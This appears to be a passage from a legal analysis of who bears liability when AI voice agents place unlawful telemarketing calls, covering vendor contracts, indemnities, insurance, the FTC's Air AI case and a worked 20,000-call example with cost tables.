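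A homeowner's wiretap claim in California could also depend on which of two current Synthflow documents applies, both dated May 13, 2026. Synthflow promises resellers on its white-label plan that it will not train AI models on their calls, while US businesses that buy directly give it the right to use their calls for training.

Without audit rights, the end business has little support for its own record-keeping. Synthflow may delete call data at its discretion unless the law forbids it, and Vapi may delete a customer's files once the service ends. Some vendors reserve the right to monitor their customers, but that right doesn't give a roofing firm access to what the vendor sees. For example, LiveKit supplies software for real-time voice agents, and its *Terms of Service* allow it to monitor usage and suspend customers who break its AI rules.

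### Whom the terms bind

A homeowner who sues never agreed to any of these contracts, so she can sue any company the law makes responsible. Vapi's customers give up class actions against it and agree to limit its liability, but she has done neither. Synthflow's US terms state that the platform and its customer are not each other's agents, but a similar clause failed to protect Dish. The contracts matter afterward, when the company that paid her seeks repayment from another.

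Regulators are in the same position. The FCC can fine a carrier regardless of what its customers have promised, and the FTC can pursue a platform even if every reseller has agreed to indemnify it. A court may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone else's penalty, particularly if the wrongdoing was deliberate.

Contracts can still affect a homeowner's case as evidence. Royal's explicit ban on robocalls helped it win, but Dish's power to impose business rules helped prove that its dealers were its agents. A strict contract with its reseller could likewise make a roofing firm look like the reseller's principal. That risk is a poor reason to go without one, because a firm whose name the voice agent speaks on every call is probably responsible already.

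### What an indemnity is worth

A reseller can promise to cover any loss, but many resellers own too little to pay a large one, often just a few computers and next month's fees. An owner who receives a demand for $2 million may close the company, and the end business would then have to show grounds for holding the owner personally liable.

A liability cap can reduce the payment even when the other company could afford more. AgentVoice (2025), a small vendor, limits its liability to customers without a signed master agreement to $100, a fifth of the basic $500 TCPA award for one call. Vapi's liability to a reseller that pays it $2,000 a month is capped at $24,000, which covers the basic award for 48 illegal calls. A voice agent making calls in parallel could place that many within minutes.

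Unusually, Vapi's cap limits what "each party" owes and makes no exception for indemnities. A customer could argue that its promise to cover Vapi's TCPA losses is also capped at a year's fees. Vapi would answer that such a low limit makes the promise nearly pointless. A reseller that copies these terms for its own customers should decide before any dispute which reading it wants.

Ordinary business insurance usually won't cover the loss. The standard US general liability policy excludes claims under the TCPA and similar laws, including laws against recording people. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI. Other kinds of policy may not cover the loss either. In *Los Angeles Lakers v. Federal Insurance* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a TCPA suit over text messages was a privacy claim, which the basketball team's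 directors and officers policy excluded.

In *ACE American Insurance v. DISH Network* (2018), the Tenth Circuit held that the TCPA's statutory damages were penalties, which Colorado's public policy did not allow a company to insure against. The Illinois Supreme Court had decided in a 2013 junk fax case that the basic $500 in damages was not a penalty, so whether a company can insure against these damages depends partly on the state. Businesses often check each other's coverage with a one-page certificate, which usually doesn't list the exclusions. An end business needs to read the reseller's policy and look for wording that covers both TCPA claims and AI-generated calls.

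### What Air AI promised its resellers

The FTC's case against Air AI, an Arizona seller of voice-agent software, concerned the people who bought the right to resell it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company and its affiliates charged $25,000 to $100,000 for a license to use and resell the software, and $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of business coaching and software. The FTC alleged that customers lost about $19 million from February 2023 onward.

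Air AI allegedly described its agent as needing "zero management" and able to hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes. According to a marketing video, a reseller would earn about $10,000 a year from a client using ten agents and $1 million a month from a client using 12,000. Both figures work out to about $83 per agent per month, but the larger one assumes that a new reseller can persuade a company to deploy 12,000 agents.

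The complaint describes one license holder who spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The agent read aloud parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover. He decided he could not show it to the client. The FTC alleged that many license holders never managed to resell the software.

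Air AI's sales pitch relied heavily on a buyback guarantee. In its license contracts, the company offered to buy the license back for the full price if the customer was dissatisfied "for any other reason at all", but only after the first 120 days, and often only if the customer met conditions such as making a certain number of calls. Air AI rarely paid, according to the complaint. In August 2024 one of its owners emailed several customers that the owners had spent all their money and could not yet pay the outstanding refunds. The company allegedly kept selling licenses.

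The parties settled before any court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC asked the judge to approve the agreement in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), filed on March 24. The agreement includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants would pay only $50,000 because, according to the FTC, they could not afford the rest. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities. The FTC's case page lists the matter as pending.

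If the FTC divided the $50,000 in proportion to the alleged losses, someone who had paid $100,000 for a license would get back about $263. The case was about misleading buyers, not unwanted calls, but an indemnity is also limited by what the party giving it can pay. A roofing firm's reseller may have spent their savings on a license and have neither working software nor the money to honor the indemnity.

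The FTC brought part of the case under its Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers of certain money-making opportunities to give buyers a disclosure document and support their earnings claims. A company that advertises what resellers can earn through its white-label program should check whether the rule applies to it.

### A campaign of 20,000 calls

Suppose an insurance agency, Elm Street Insurance, buys a white-label voice agent from a reseller to sell car insurance. Elm Street buys a list of phone numbers from a lead generator and sends it to the reseller. The reseller writes the prompt, uploads the list to the platform and starts the campaign. The agent calls 20,000 people once each and says it is calling from Elm Street. None of them is on the Do Not Call Registry or lives in a state with stricter rules than federal law.

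The calls fall into three groups:

- 14,400 went to people who had given sound written consent to calls from Elm Street.
- 5,000 went to people whose consent form named only the website's "marketing partners".
- 600 went to people who had asked Elm Street to stop calling. Elm Street had emailed their numbers to the reseller, which never added them to the platform's suppression list.

The 600 calls are the easier part of the plaintiffs' case. At $500 each, they create an exposure of $300,000. The other 5,000 calls would add $2.5 million if the consent fails, for a total of $2.8 million. If a court tripled every award, the range would be $900,000 to $8.4 million. (It could be higher still, because the Sixth Circuit has allowed separate awards under the voice rule and the do-not-call rules for the same call.)

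Almost 90% of the basic exposure therefore depends on two words on a web form. One click can cover several companies, but this form never named Elm Street, so Elm Street would probably lose on this point, though less certainly than on the opt-outs. All 5,000 people used the same form, so a court is likely to decide the question for all of them at once. If Elm Street's lawyers put the chance of losing at 70%, the expected basic award is $2.05 million, and each ten-percentage-point change in that chance changes the expected award by $250,000.

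The earlier tests give these likely results:

| Company | Did it make the calls? | Does it answer for the reseller? | What did it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead generator | No, it only sold numbers | No | Its form did not name Elm Street |
| Elm Street | Probably not | Probably yes, because it hired the reseller and lent its name | It had passed on the opt-outs and assumed the reseller had blocked them |
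| Reseller | Yes, it loaded the list and started the calls | Liable for its own calls | It had the opt-outs in its inbox |
| Platform | Probably not, because its customer ran the campaign | No | Nobody had complained to it |
| Model provider | No, it had no part in choosing whom to call | No | Nothing about consent |
| Carrier | No | No | Call patterns only, though the FCC could ask whether it checked its customer |

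Elm Street has one good argument about the 600 calls, which is that it told the reseller not to make them. In *Jones*, a clear instruction helped defeat a claim of actual authority. But the reseller was calling in Elm Street's name, as part of a campaign Elm Street had ordered, so a plaintiff could still argue apparent authority. The FCC's rules also make a seller liable when another company keeps its do-not-call list and fails to honor a request. The example assumes Elm Street loses.

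A court is most likely to triple the awards for people who had opted out, because the reseller had their requests and called them anyway. If it tripled only those awards, the total would be $3.4 million. Elm Street could owe the higher amount even though it did its own part correctly, since the *Krakauer* court held Dish liable for its dealer's willfulness.

### Who ends up paying

Suppose Elm Street's contract divides losses by who did which task. Elm Street covers problems with the list it supplied, and the reseller covers its own mistakes in running the campaign. The reseller therefore owes Elm Street $300,000 for the missed opt-outs, calculated at the basic rate, but nothing for the 5,000 badly worded consents. The reseller has no insurance that covers the claim and can pay only $150,000.

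The platform's terms cap its liability to the reseller at $24,000, a year's fees. The table assumes that the platform pays the full $24,000 and that the money reaches Elm Street.

| Result in court | Total owed | Reseller and platform pay | Elm Street bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 600 calls were illegal | $300,000 | $174,000 | $126,000 |
| All 5,600 were illegal | $2,800,000 | $174,000 | $2,626,000 |
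| All 5,600, with only the opt-out awards tripled | $3,400,000 | $174,000 | $3,226,000 |
| All 5,600, with every award tripled | $8,400,000 | $174,000 | $8,226,000 |

Elm Street pays about 94% of the loss in the second row, and most of that is fair under the contract because Elm Street chose the list. The first row is harder to defend, because Elm Street sent the opt-outs to the right company. It still bears $126,000 because the reseller can't pay for its own mistake.

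The $24,000 is also a high estimate, because a cap limits what a platform pays only if it is liable, and here the platform has probably done nothing wrong. Under terms like Vapi's, it owes the reseller no indemnity for TCPA claims, and Elm Street has no contract with it. If the platform pays nothing, Elm Street's share in the second row rises to $2.65 million.

The platform could even reduce what Elm Street recovers. If the plaintiffs sue the platform too, and it spends $80,000 on lawyers before the court dismisses the claim, its terms let it demand that money from the reseller, which would then have only $70,000 left for Elm Street. If the cap is worded to limit the reseller's indemnity as well, the platform can take no more than $24,000, leaving $126,000.

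Elm Street could also seek compensation from the lead generator, which the table leaves out. Many lead contracts limit the remedy for a bad lead to a replacement or a refund. With a refund of $20 a lead, Elm Street would recover $100,000 for leads that had exposed it to $2.5 million in damages.

### If one fact changes

If the reseller had chosen the list, its indemnity would cover all $2.8 million instead of $300,000. But the reseller has only $150,000, so Elm Street would still bear $2,626,000. The change could help Elm Street in court, because it would look less like a company that had disregarded the law. If the reseller had secretly added people in states where Elm Street doesn't sell insurance, Elm Street could also argue, as the business in *Bridgeview* did, that it never authorized those calls. And Elm Street would no longer have to repay the reseller if the plaintiffs sued the reseller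 over the list.

A platform that ignored complaints would make much more difference, because it may have money. Suppose dozens of people told the platform after the first 4,000 calls that they had never heard of Elm Street or had already asked it to stop calling, and the platform let the other 16,000 calls go ahead. If the illegal calls were spread evenly through the campaign, 4,480 illegal calls came after the warnings, with an exposure of $2.24 million.

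The plaintiffs could then argue that the platform knowingly allowed illegal calls and should count as a caller. A judge who reads the statute narrowly might disagree. The FTC could also pursue the platform for assisting the calls to people who had opted out. The $24,000 cap does not apply to either claim. If the platform agreed in a settlement to pay half of the $2.24 million, and the reseller still paid its $150,000, Elm Street's share would fall to $1.53 million. The platform could seek repayment from the reseller, but the reseller would have no money left.

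If all the calls went to Texas, the exposure could grow without anyone else paying more of it. The Fifth Circuit's ruling that consent need not be in writing doesn't fix Elm Street's problem with the 5,000 forms, which is whom they name.

Texas law also lets people sue over calls that violate the TCPA, with a basic award of $500 and up to $1,500 for a knowing violation. Whether people can collect under both laws for one call is open to dispute. If they can, the basic exposure would double to $5.6 million, and Elm Street would bear $5,426,000 after the same $174,000 in payments. Elm Street could argue that only the reseller owes the Texas award, because the Texas law allows suits against whoever originated the call.

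### The terms that would have helped most

The most valuable contract term would have been one that prevented the 5,000 calls. Elm Street could have agreed to pay only for leads with a saved copy of a consent form that named Elm Street, and barred the reseller from calling anyone without one. It would have lost a quarter of its list but avoided $2.5 million in exposure. Even an unlimited indemnity from the same reseller would have brought in no more than $150,000.

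The contract could have covered the opt-outs with a similar condition, letting Elm Street add numbers directly to the platform's suppression list and requiring the reseller to confirm, before starting, that the list was complete. That would have prevented the $300,000 exposure without relying on someone at the reseller to read an email.

Elm Street could also have limited the first batch to 500 calls and allowed no more until it had checked the consent records and suppression list. If the batch had the same mix as the whole campaign, about 140 of those calls would have been illegal, for an exposure of $70,000. This term is useful even when nobody knows what will go wrong, and it delays the campaign by only a few days.

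Next, the insurance, indemnity and liability cap need to match each other. Suppose the reseller had carried a $1 million policy that covered TCPA claims. On the original facts, it would have brought Elm Street only another $150,000, the unpaid half of what the reseller owed for the opt-outs, because the reseller never promised to cover losses from the list. If the reseller had chosen the list, the same policy could have paid the full $1 million and reduced Elm Street's share to $1,626,000. Any cap in the reseller's contract would also need an exception for the indemnity, or the insurer could refuse to pay more than the cap.

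Elm Street would have had less success asking the platform for an unlimited indemnity. A platform that earns $2,000 a month from a reseller has no reason to accept millions of dollars in risk from that reseller's customers. The platform might more readily have agreed to identify itself to Elm Street, keep the campaign's records for five years, and pause the calls at Elm Street's request. Those promises would have cost it little, and the last would have let Elm Street stop the campaign even if the reseller didn't answer the phone.
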